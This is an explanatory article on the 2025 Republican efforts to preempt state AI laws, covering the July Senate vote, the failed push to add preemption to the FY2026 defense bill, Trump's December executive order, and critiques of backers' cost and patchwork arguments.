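# The push to add federal preemption of state AI laws to the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act

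## Federal preemption, state AI laws and the 99–1 Senate vote of July 2025

In November 2025, Republican leaders in the US House of Representatives tried to use the annual defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), to stop states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. Congress reliably passes the NDAA, so members often try to attach unrelated proposals to it. News of the plan broke on November 17, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), and President Donald Trump backed it on social media the next day. Congress passed the bill in December without such a provision, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws, which The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Update* (2026) covers. Earlier that year, on July 1, the Senate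 had voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar measure from a budget bill. Accounts of the autumn attempt usually start with that vote count, which is easy to misread.

### Preemption and moratorium

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state law on the same matter. In this debate, a moratorium is a ban on states enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. It may or may not come with federal rules to replace the state ones.

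A federal transparency standard would affect California's SB 53 differently from a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. SB 53 requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. If Congress passed its own transparency rule, with much the same disclosures going to a federal agency, and barred states from adding to it, SB 53 would lose its force, but developers would still have to publish and report. If Congress only barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, SB 53 would stay on the books, but no one could make developers comply with it until the ban ended and California could resume enforcement.

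Lawyers distinguish preemption from a moratorium, though politicians often call both preemption. Preemption commits the federal government to a policy of its own. Congress had no general AI policy in 2025, which is why Zweifel-Keegan, in *Policy analysis*, described the moratorium as a fallback. An expert interviewed by the Kiowa County Press said the proposal's lack of any regulatory structure was new, even by the standards of technology and telecom law.

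The backers had a precedent in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access, initially for three years. Zweifel-Keegan thought the comparison only partly held. A tax on an online sale clearly falls within interstate commerce, which Congress may regulate, but state rules on AI development are less closely tied to it. He expected lawsuits if the measure passed.

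### The state laws at stake

Thirty-eight states adopted more than 100 AI measures in the first half of 2025, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by Built In. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. It found 210 in 42 states, of which 20 had become law or at least cleared the legislature. So most of the 100-plus measures probably put little or no burden on AI companies.

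Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favored a moratorium, gave a larger figure of "over 1,000 AI-related laws". Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, which quoted him, put the tally at nearly 100 laws in force and nearly 1,000 more pending, so most of the "laws" in Thierer's figure were still bills.

A few laws mattered more than the totals. California's SB 53 was the most prominent of the year, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier AI safety bill from its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which was awaiting the governor's decision in late 2025, would require developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems) to disclose their safety plans and any safety incidents, according to IAPP's *US state AI legislation*. Colorado's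 law focuses more on uses of AI than on the models themselves. It requires developers and users of "high-risk" systems to meet transparency, monitoring and anti-discrimination requirements, according to Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI*. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the country music industry championed, restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.

The first proposed moratorium, which the Senate rejected in July 2025, would have applied to Colorado's AI law and any that states passed later. By November, states had passed more, including California's SB 53.

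### From a flat ban to a condition on broadband money

The first attempt to preempt state AI laws began in May 2025, when Republicans were putting together the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending cuts. They used reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority instead of the sixty votes most bills need to advance. The House Energy and Commerce Committee published its part of the bill shortly before a session on May 13. It included the ban on state AI laws and $500 million for the Department of Commerce to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI.

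Zweifel-Keegan attributed that placement to the Senate's Byrd rule, which bars from a reconciliation bill any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other aim. The drafters therefore needed to tie theirs to spending. As he reconstructed their argument, differing AI rules across the 50 states, which backers called a patchwork, would slow the spread of the products the department was going to buy. He expected critics to find this contrived.

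The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, after the late changes to its AI text described in IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* barred states and localities, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems included any process built on statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score or recommendation and materially influences a human decision, so a résumé filter or a credit score would seem to count.

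The exceptions take some untangling. States could go on enforcing any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. Any other law within the ban had to meet three conditions to survive:

- Its primary purpose and effect had to be to help AI along, for instance by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits.
- It could not impose requirements on design, performance, data handling, documentation or liability, unless they came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way.
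- Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost and equal for comparable systems.

Zweifel-Keegan read the committee's draft as preempting laws that single out AI, like Colorado's, but not technology-neutral laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection. That was probably the intention. But to be exempt under the House text, a law had to meet all three conditions, including having the primary purpose of helping companies deploy AI, which no civil rights statute has. A court might have held that such a statute does not regulate AI at all, but that would have required litigation.

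In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal funding so that it could meet the reconciliation rules. His committee's text, released on June 5, added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, through which the federal government pays states to extend internet access. (The House bill provided the same sum, but for the Commerce Department's own computers.) States could spend the new money on AI infrastructure, but any state that took it had to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years, which the drafters now called a "temporary pause". In theory, a state could keep enforcing its laws by turning down the money.

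Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a much larger sum was at risk, the $42 billion that Congress had given BEAD in 2021. Reason reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions fit the rules, cleared the measure in late June after the committee specified that the condition would not apply to all of that money. Cantwell said on June 25 that the revised text still held the $42 billion hostage, according to her account in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

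The drafting partly supported her. Under the later compromise, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), a state that accepted new money and then broke the pause could lose "grant funds awarded" to it, and the clause did not limit the loss to the new money. It would not have applied to a state that took no money from the new fund.

The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, so four Republicans could strike the provision if every Democrat joined them. In June The Texas Tribune counted four Republicans among the provision's firmest opponents: Rand Paul (Kentucky), Ron Johnson (Wisconsin), Josh Hawley (Missouri) and Marsha Blackburn (Tennessee). Cruz's fellow Texas senator, John Cornyn, also had concerns, because Texas had just enacted a broad AI law that would likely have put the state's share of the money in doubt.

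### The Cruz–Blackburn deal

Blackburn was the obvious person to win over, since she wanted to protect laws on recording artists and on child sexual abuse material, which a measure could exempt. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed on new language that cut the pause to five years and added exemptions. States could still apply "generally applicable" laws, such as those on child online safety, deceptive business practices, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The new text also put an "or" between the first two of the old conditions, so a general law no longer had to have the purpose of promoting AI to stay in force.

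To qualify for the carve-outs, a law had to deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The Institute for Law and AI warned that this phrase would lead to lawsuits and fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, replied that the wider exemption for general laws made those laws more likely to survive. Both could be right, since Chilson was comparing the deal with the earlier text and the critics were comparing it with no moratorium.

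The wording was also a problem because it gave child safety and voice protection as examples of generally applicable laws, and a statute written specifically for AI chatbots or AI voice clones is arguably not general. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* includes the objection that companies could use the vague standard to challenge nearly any state law in court.

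Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the agreement fell through during the Senate's voting session. On Monday night, Blackburn withdrew her support and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision.

The Senate was by then in a vote-a-rama, the long run of amendment votes held before it passes a reconciliation bill. Cruz called up the compromise, said that Trump had told him it was "a terrific agreement", blamed outside interests for its collapse and withdrew it. He then suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which records no names, because many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter. Blackburn asked for a roll call.

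### Reading the tally

The vote came after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1 (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The Congressional Record files it under June 30 because the Senate sat through the night without adjourning. A yea was a vote to strike the moratorium. Roll call 363 records 99 yeas, including Cruz, and one nay, from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, and the Senate Periodical Press Gallery's floor log (2025) has the same total. Some reports wrongly name Cruz as the lone dissenter. Tillis opposed the budget bill as a whole, so his vote is weak evidence that he favored the moratorium.

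Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the result "a clear rejection" of federal efforts to impose a decade-long moratorium. That description is fair for the ten-year measure, but Hung says the Senate struck section 43201(c), which was the House's flat ban. The Senate instead struck section 40012, Cruz's funding condition, and never voted on a flat ban.

The 99–1 vote is much weaker evidence of how senators felt about preemption. Once Blackburn had left the deal, the provision was going to lose, and its supporters had little reason to go on record for it. Its own author voted to remove it. The tally exists only because Blackburn did not accept a voice vote.

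The Senate never voted on the five-year compromise. Cruz told the Senate that it "would have passed easily", and Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, said it had looked hours earlier as though the measure might survive. But it is doubtful that the compromise would have passed easily. Susan Collins of Maine joined the effort to strike the provision, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. She, Hawley, Paul and Johnson could have defeated the compromise together with a united Democratic side, even if Blackburn had voted for it. It is unknown whether all four would have opposed the softer text.

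Blackburn said that states must remain free to protect their citizens until Congress passes "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy (Insurance Journal, 2025). She objected to blocking state laws before then, but had not publicly opposed preemption itself. Cantwell, too, said after the vote that she wanted a national framework for AI.

The episode establishes less than the 99–1 tally suggests, but it was bad news for anyone planning another attempt. Republicans had 53 seats, needed only a simple majority, and had a president who liked the compromise. They still could not unite behind a moratorium that would have blocked state rules without setting federal ones, and that many Republican governors and attorneys general opposed.

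The Senate passed the budget bill later that day, 51 to 50, and Trump signed it on July 4. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, chairman of the House committee that wrote the original ban, said he would keep working on it: "hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end."

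## The attempt to put preemption in the defense bill, November to December 2025

Congress has passed most of its AI legislation since late 2022 through the annual defense bill, as Kraus (2026) observed in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. By November 2025, it was one of the few bills still likely to pass that year. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, called it "the last train leaving the station in 2025" in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025).

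The House and the Senate had each passed a version of the bill earlier in the year. Neither version contained AI preemption, as MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that opposed preemption. Supporters therefore had to add it late. Lima-Strong (2025) described two ways to do this in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*. Leaders could write it into the compromise text that the two Armed Services committees were negotiating in private, or offer it as a separate amendment when the bill reached the floor of each chamber.

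With a floor amendment, members would have voted on preemption by itself. If preemption was in the compromise text, a member who disliked it could stop it only by voting against the whole defense bill, including a pay raise for the troops. The compromise text was therefore a much better route for preemption's backers, but using it also gave the Armed Services committees a say.

### The four-corners custom

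Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told Politico he was "going to be opposed to" the provision, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. The reason he gave was that an outside measure needs the approval of the "four corners" of the committees of jurisdiction before it can go into the defense bill, and he understood that this one did not have it.

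The four corners of the committees of jurisdiction are the top Republican and top Democrat on the House and Senate committees responsible for a subject. For AI, those were Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone on House Energy and Commerce, and Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell on Senate Commerce. Guthrie and Cruz, the Republicans, had backed the summer moratorium, while the two Democrats opposed it. Pallone said at a November 18 hearing that Congress had no reason to stop states from regulating AI's harms when it had passed no similar law of its own, Common Dreams (2025) reported. Cantwell had dismissed even the softened summer version as "just another giveaway to tech companies" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*.

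Rogers was describing a custom, and House leaders could in principle have overruled him. But the defense bill needs votes from both parties, and it is less likely to lose them over an outside measure if the senior Democrats responsible for the subject have already accepted that measure. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, also opposed the AI language, so its backers faced resistance from both parties among the people writing the final text.

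Rogers did not object to preemption itself, at least in that remark, and would presumably have agreed to language that Pallone and Cantwell could accept. Pallone objected to blocking state laws with no federal law in place, so a bill with substantial federal rules might have won his support. The two parties were unlikely to agree on those rules in the few weeks left.

### Sixty votes instead of fifty

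In the summer, the backers were using a reconciliation bill, so they could lose three of the Senate's 53 Republicans and still win with the vice president breaking the tie. The NDAA needed 60 votes to advance. Transformer's *Preemption isn't looking any better second time round* described this change as crucial.

Even if all 53 Republicans voted for a defense bill with preemption in it, the backers needed seven Democrats, plus one more for each Republican who defected. If Blackburn, Collins, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson had all held out again, as they had at some point in the summer, the backers would have needed 12.

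Senate Democrats could block the bill with 41 of their 47 votes. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called the provision "a poison pill" on the day the plan became public and promised to block it. On November 20, Markey and Warren (2025), the Democratic senators from Massachusetts, asked their colleagues to oppose any version of the NDAA that included the moratorium and told them that Democrats had "direct control" over whether it became law.

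They were right about the numbers, but it is less certain that 41 Democrats would have held up military pay and weapons programs over AI, and the Senate never tested this. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported on December 1 that congressional leaders would not let the AI dispute sink the defense bill. That favored opponents of preemption, since the leaders could end the dispute by leaving the provision out.

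### From Scalise's announcement to the final text

Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, made the plan public on Monday, November 17, when he told Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, that leaders were considering putting preemption in the NDAA. The two chambers were already in "endgame negotiations" (Mitchell, 2025, *Moratorium on state AI regulation reemerges*). Negotiators hoped to finish the bill before Thanksgiving, on November 27.

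Trump endorsed the idea in a post on Tuesday evening, writing "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," according to StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that Scalise was leading the drive with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

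On Wednesday, November 19, Transformer published a draft executive order dated the same day. The draft directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it judged "onerous". It singled out California's SB 53 as "a complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law". According to Transformer, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick began using the draft to pressure Congress almost immediately.

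Lutnick was well placed to make the threat because his department would have judged the state laws and withheld the money. In the summer, Republicans protecting their states' internet grants had resisted tying them to AI rules, but Trump could now try something similar without a vote. Republicans who worried about those grants, or who wanted exemptions for child safety laws, had some reason to prefer a bill that Congress could shape. But the threat worked only on members who thought the order would survive in court. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim called the order "legally shaky" and expected politicians to call the bluff.

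On Thursday, November 20, House Republican leaders asked the White House to hold back its executive order on state AI laws, reportedly to allow time for negotiations in Congress. By Friday the White House had put the order on hold, two sources told Reuters (*White House pauses executive order that would seek to preempt state laws*, 2025). Meanwhile, the House's target date for releasing the defense bill slipped to December 1.

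The talks continued over the Thanksgiving recess without a breakthrough. On Tuesday, December 2, John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, said that the White House was still looking for workable language that preserved states' rights. "Both sides are kind of dug in," he said, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal. Later that day Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, though he was still looking at other places for it. *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) reported the same day that Rogers thought the proposal had "lost its momentum" and lacked support.

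Rogers had planned to release the compromise that Thursday, but it came out on the evening of Sunday, December 7, without AI preemption. Negotiators also left out two other outside proposals, an expansion of IVF coverage and a housing package, according to the headline of the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025). The House passed the bill on December 10, the date of a statement from Congressman Wittman's office, *Wittman Releases Statement Following Final Passage of FY26 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

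The preemption provision was in neither chamber's version of the bill and not in the final text. Its backers circulated proposals for it during the negotiations but failed to get any adopted. Some accounts, however, say Congress put the provision in the bill and then took it out. The Washington Stand, for example, wrote that it "appeared in the NDAA".

### The competing drafts

No one published the text of those proposals, and there was probably no single text. Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* reported on November 20, citing sources, that several were going around Washington, from language mirroring California's new AI law to a "limited preemption model", and that all were in flux. Cruz and Scalise had both been offering language to colleagues, according to another Axios report that Adams cited.

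The California-style language would presumably have turned requirements like those of SB 53 into a federal standard and barred states from setting their own. "Limited preemption" could mean overriding only some kinds of state law, which would fit Bloomberg's report that the provision would preempt "some state laws", with the efforts in New York and California as the main targets. It could also mean a broad ban on state AI laws with many exceptions. Bloomberg's December 2 story adds only that some of the proposals would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards, which implies that others would have overridden state rules without setting federal ones.

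No one outside the talks knew whether the NDAA provision was a ten-year ban, though some reports described it as one. The ten-year figure came from the House's budget bill in May, and Cruz had cut the period to five years by the end of June. An estimate from a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, probably added to the confusion. The group calculated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, and S&P Global (2025) reported the figure in a story about the defense bill. The group's choice to model ten years doesn't show what the drafts contained. Markey and Warren, who were trying to alarm their colleagues, wrote of a "multi-year holiday" from state oversight but didn't say how many years. Two days after Scalise's retreat, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) still described the text as unclear.

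The uncertainty also makes the opposition hard to judge. Senators who rejected a moratorium might have considered a federal version of SB 53, but there is no public record of which draft any of them saw.

### What Speaker Johnson did

Accounts of the attempt often credit it to "House Republican leaders", a group headed by Speaker Mike Johnson of Louisiana. Johnson favored the policy and had refused to remove the ten-year moratorium during the fight over the summer tax bill, citing its "national security implications", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Johnson Says Hotly Contested Provision Will Stay Tucked Away*.

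Johnson's part in the autumn is less clear. Scalise made the announcement in November and conceded in December. Transformer's report on the request to delay the executive order, and Axios's and Semafor's reports on the push for the provision, referred to the House leadership in general and did not name Johnson. Two opponents gave different impressions of him in the same week. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, suggested at the November 18 hearing that the moratorium was a topic "in the speaker's office". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told StateScoop that he had not seen much advocacy from Johnson or Thune. Both could be right if Johnson was working on it privately, but Trahan was making a political attack and Walter could judge only by what was public.

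On December 1, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said that the proposal "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet", although Republican leaders had been pressing for it for two weeks. He may have meant that they had not yet raised it with Democratic leaders, which would fit Rogers's complaint that the four corners had not agreed.

In his statement on the final bill, Johnson celebrated that it wrote 15 of Trump's executive orders into law but did not mention AI preemption (Office of the Speaker, *Speaker Johnson Statement on the FY26 NDAA*, 2025). He returned to the subject in March 2026, when he and other senior Republicans promised to work "across the aisle" to enact a White House framework for AI, according to Salcedo (2026), *Johnson Says GOP to Work With Democrats to Implement AI Policy*. He supported preemption before and after the defense bill, but there is little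 evidence that he personally led the attempt to include it.

### The executive order as fallback

On Monday, December 8, the morning after negotiators released the bill, Trump announced in a post that he would sign a "ONE RULE Executive Order" that week. StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* (2025) quotes the post. He had held the order back to give Congress time, and now used it as a substitute for a law. He signed it on December 11. A photograph published with Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) shows Cruz and Lutnick beside him at the signing.

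The signed text, in Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps the main parts of the November draft as Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* had summarized them. It contains no rule for AI companies to follow. Trump instead gave instructions to his own officials and to two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC):

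| Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court | 30 days |
| Commerce secretary | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws and any that the task force should take up | 90 days |
| Commerce secretary | Make states with such laws ineligible for the part of their BEAD broadband money not spent on building networks | 90 days |
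| Federal agencies | Consider requiring states that receive discretionary grants not to pass or enforce conflicting AI laws | None |
| FCC chairman | Open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws |
| FTC chairman | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs | 90 days |
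| Sacks and the president's science adviser | Write a recommendation to Congress for a preemptive federal law | None |

Trump dropped the draft's attack on SB 53 and named only Colorado's law, which he accused of pushing AI models toward false results. SB 53 was still a likely target because Commerce had to look for state laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and the FCC's proposed standard would overlap with California's reporting rules.

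The recommendation to Congress could not include a proposal to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most data center matters, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the recommendation. The section on the task force has none, so the attorney general could in theory sue over a child safety law that the White House would not ask Congress to override.

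An executive order, unlike a federal statute, is an instruction to the executive branch, and a president can use one only within powers given by the Constitution or Congress. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that wanted a single federal standard, said "only Congress can actually enact one". During the NDAA talks, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had doubted that the White House could do much more than urge Congress to act. Trump partly conceded the point in his order, which calls for work with Congress on a national standard and presents the other steps as a stopgap.

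If Congress had preempted a state's AI law, a company that the state sued under that law could cite the federal statute and ask the judge to dismiss the case. The company could not use Trump's order that way because, under its final section, the order creates no right that a party can enforce in court.

The order's other tools depend on judges or on earlier acts of Congress. The task force must persuade a court that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules or is otherwise unlawful, and the law generally stays in force unless the court blocks it. The FCC can preempt state rules only where Congress has given it authority over the subject, and an FTC policy statement does not bind judges. Congress also sets the basic terms of federal grants, so Trump told Commerce to withhold the broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal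 law".

Even so, states had a lot of money at stake. Broadband Breakfast reported that they expected to have about $21 billion of BEAD money left after paying for their networks, compared with the $500 million in new money that Cruz had offered in the summer. A state legislature might drop an AI bill to avoid risking the state's share or facing a Justice Department lawsuit, even one the state would have won.

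## The backers: Trump, the AI industry and Leading the Future

Trump argued for overriding state AI laws in the same November 18 post in which he told Congress to use the defense bill. He wrote that AI investment was making the US economy the "HOTTEST" in the world and that "overregulation by the States" put that at risk. He also claimed that some states were trying to build diversity ideology into AI models, producing "Woke AI". He wanted "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and promised that it would protect children and prevent censorship, according to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws*.

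Business groups made the economic argument in more detail. They also said that state rules hurt small firms most and that slowing American companies would help China.

### Fifty sets of rules

David Sacks, who led the drive for the provision with Scalise, has described "fifty states going in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures. On the day of Trump's post, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, that a business operating nationwide must in practice follow the strictest state's law everywhere, even if it is based in a state with few rules.

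Most of those bills never become law, and most of the laws that pass place no requirements on AI companies. MultiState tracked 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025, of which states enacted 136. Of those 136 laws, 110 (81%) put no mandate on private developers or on businesses that use AI. Almost half of the new laws restricted deepfakes, and another 19 covered only the government's own use of AI. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) found that 33 of 276 state laws since 2023, passed by twelve states, regulated developers or business users. Hayden called preemption a normal part of American law and was not arguing against it as such.

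These counts weaken Sacks's argument but do not fully rebut the Chamber's, because one strict law in a large state can change what a company sells everywhere. Supporters of preemption made that point in a January 2026 letter to Congress, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), warning that a few states could end up setting "de facto national standards".

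That is a reasonable complaint about California's influence over the rest of the country, but if every large developer follows SB 53 nationwide, developers face one standard rather than a patchwork. State laws would truly conflict only if two states made incompatible demands, and neither the Chamber nor the letter's signatories gave an example. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, agreed that a patchwork was a poor long-run outcome. He said state lawmakers had worked together to keep their bills fairly uniform, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*.

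States kept passing AI laws after Trump signed his executive order. By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted 109 more, according to Pluribus News' *States keep passing AI laws despite Trump’s push to stop patchwork*.

### The cost estimates

The Chamber based its cost estimate on Colorado's law. The Common Sense Institute, a think tank, had projected that the law would leave Colorado with 40,000 fewer jobs by 2030. The Chamber used the same method to model Colorado's requirements nationwide. It estimated that small businesses would invest slightly less in AI, which could mean 92,000 fewer jobs. It also applied the institute's projected 1% fall in productivity to the national economy, which it said could mean up to 713,000 fewer jobs and $53.7 billion less GDP by 2030.

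No one had observed that decline, since Colorado had put off enforcing the law until June 2026. In 2025, state lawmakers introduced about a dozen bills, by MultiState's rough count, that would have put broad mandates on businesses that use AI, but no state enacted an algorithmic discrimination law like Colorado's. The estimate also doesn't measure the cost of having different laws in different states, because the same cost would arise if every state copied Colorado's law or Congress made it the federal standard.

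The Chamber's evidence on small firms has similar problems. In its survey, 65% of small businesses worried about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local rules, and a third said they would cut back on AI if they had to comply with rules like those in Colorado and California. But SB 53's main duties fall on large frontier developers, so they would not apply to the coffee shop owner in Crenshaw and Richards's example. Their most concrete figure, nearly $16,000 a year for a small business in California, includes the cost of new privacy and cybersecurity rules from the state's privacy regulator, though the Chamber says states should keep enforcing their privacy laws.

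The coalition letter makes a better version of the argument, which is that large firms can afford legal costs that would keep a startup out of the market. That is plausible for laws like Colorado's, which cover businesses that use AI as well as those that build it.

The largest number in the debate was the $600 billion in federal savings that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) promised. The association lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive noted. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, published the estimate on November 28, while the defense bill talks were stuck, in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). He suggested that Congress could use the money to send every adult citizen a $2,500 "AI dividend check". His total has two parts:

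- **Cheaper contracts, $39 billion.** The government spends about $1.3 trillion a decade on professional services such as consulting and accounting. Wagener took workers who use AI to be 15% more productive and supposed that preemption would raise AI use at these firms by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% gain, which he expected contractors to pass on in lower prices.
- **Higher tax receipts, $561 billion.** Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, had projected that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. Wagener phased this gain in from 2026 and counted 17.3% of it, the federal government's usual share of GDP, as extra revenue.

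The second part is flawed because Wagener credited preemption with the entire effect that Penn Wharton projected for AI. He compared GDP under preemption with an official baseline, so in effect he assumed that AI would add nothing beyond that baseline for ten years if states kept their laws. If he had applied his own 20% assumption to the tax receipts, they would have come to about $112 billion and the total to about $150 billion. He also gave no evidence for the 20%.

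Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (CCIA, 2025), published during the summer fight, gave a lower estimate of up to $269 billion. The total more than doubled in six months because he changed how he calculated AI's contribution to GDP, not because he had learned anything new about the cost of state laws.

### "Woke AI"

Trump's example of "Woke AI" was "Black George Washington". He was alluding to early 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator drew America's founders as people of color. No state had required that, and Colorado had not yet passed its AI law. Hayden says the administration has also called New York's RAISE Act woke, though that law is about safety plans and incident reports.

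The charge has more substance against Colorado. Its law required developers and business users to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and insurance. If unequal results can count as discrimination even when no one intended them, a company might adjust its model to even out the results, making it somewhat less accurate. Texas addressed this problem in its 2025 law, which bans using AI to intentionally discriminate but specifies that unequal impact alone does not prove intent. The dispute over how to write anti-discrimination rules for AI is real, but it is no reason to block state laws on deepfakes, chatbots or catastrophic risk.

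### The race with China

Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, accused its opponents of wanting to "open the door for China to dominate artificial intelligence", according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. Trump was still using the China argument in September 2026. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when the leaders of the major AI companies called for a slowdown and urgent federal legislation, he replied that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

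A year after the defense bill, American models still led. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common index on December 3, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 368 points. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337. An American model had reached that score 93 days earlier.

The trend is less comforting for the United States. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. But the lag varies a lot from one release to the next, and Raschka's figures leave out Chinese models with private weights and anything that labs on either side have not released.

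One year without preemption can't show whether the warning was right. No one knows how far ahead American companies would be if Congress had overridden the state laws in 2025, and many of those laws were too new to have slowed anyone by the end of 2026. Trump's order was also pressing states to hold back, so the year didn't show the effects of state regulation alone. In late 2025 Trump let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China, which probably helped Chinese developers more than an American disclosure rule could.

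### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Tech investors and executives launched Leading the Future in August 2025. It is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Its backers included OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the AI search company Perplexity, according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*.

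Leading the Future's backers copied the approach of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Josh Vlasto, who had advised Fairshake, became one of the new group's two leaders. Such a super PAC can influence politicians even if it never enters their races. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress described the message as a warning that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target.

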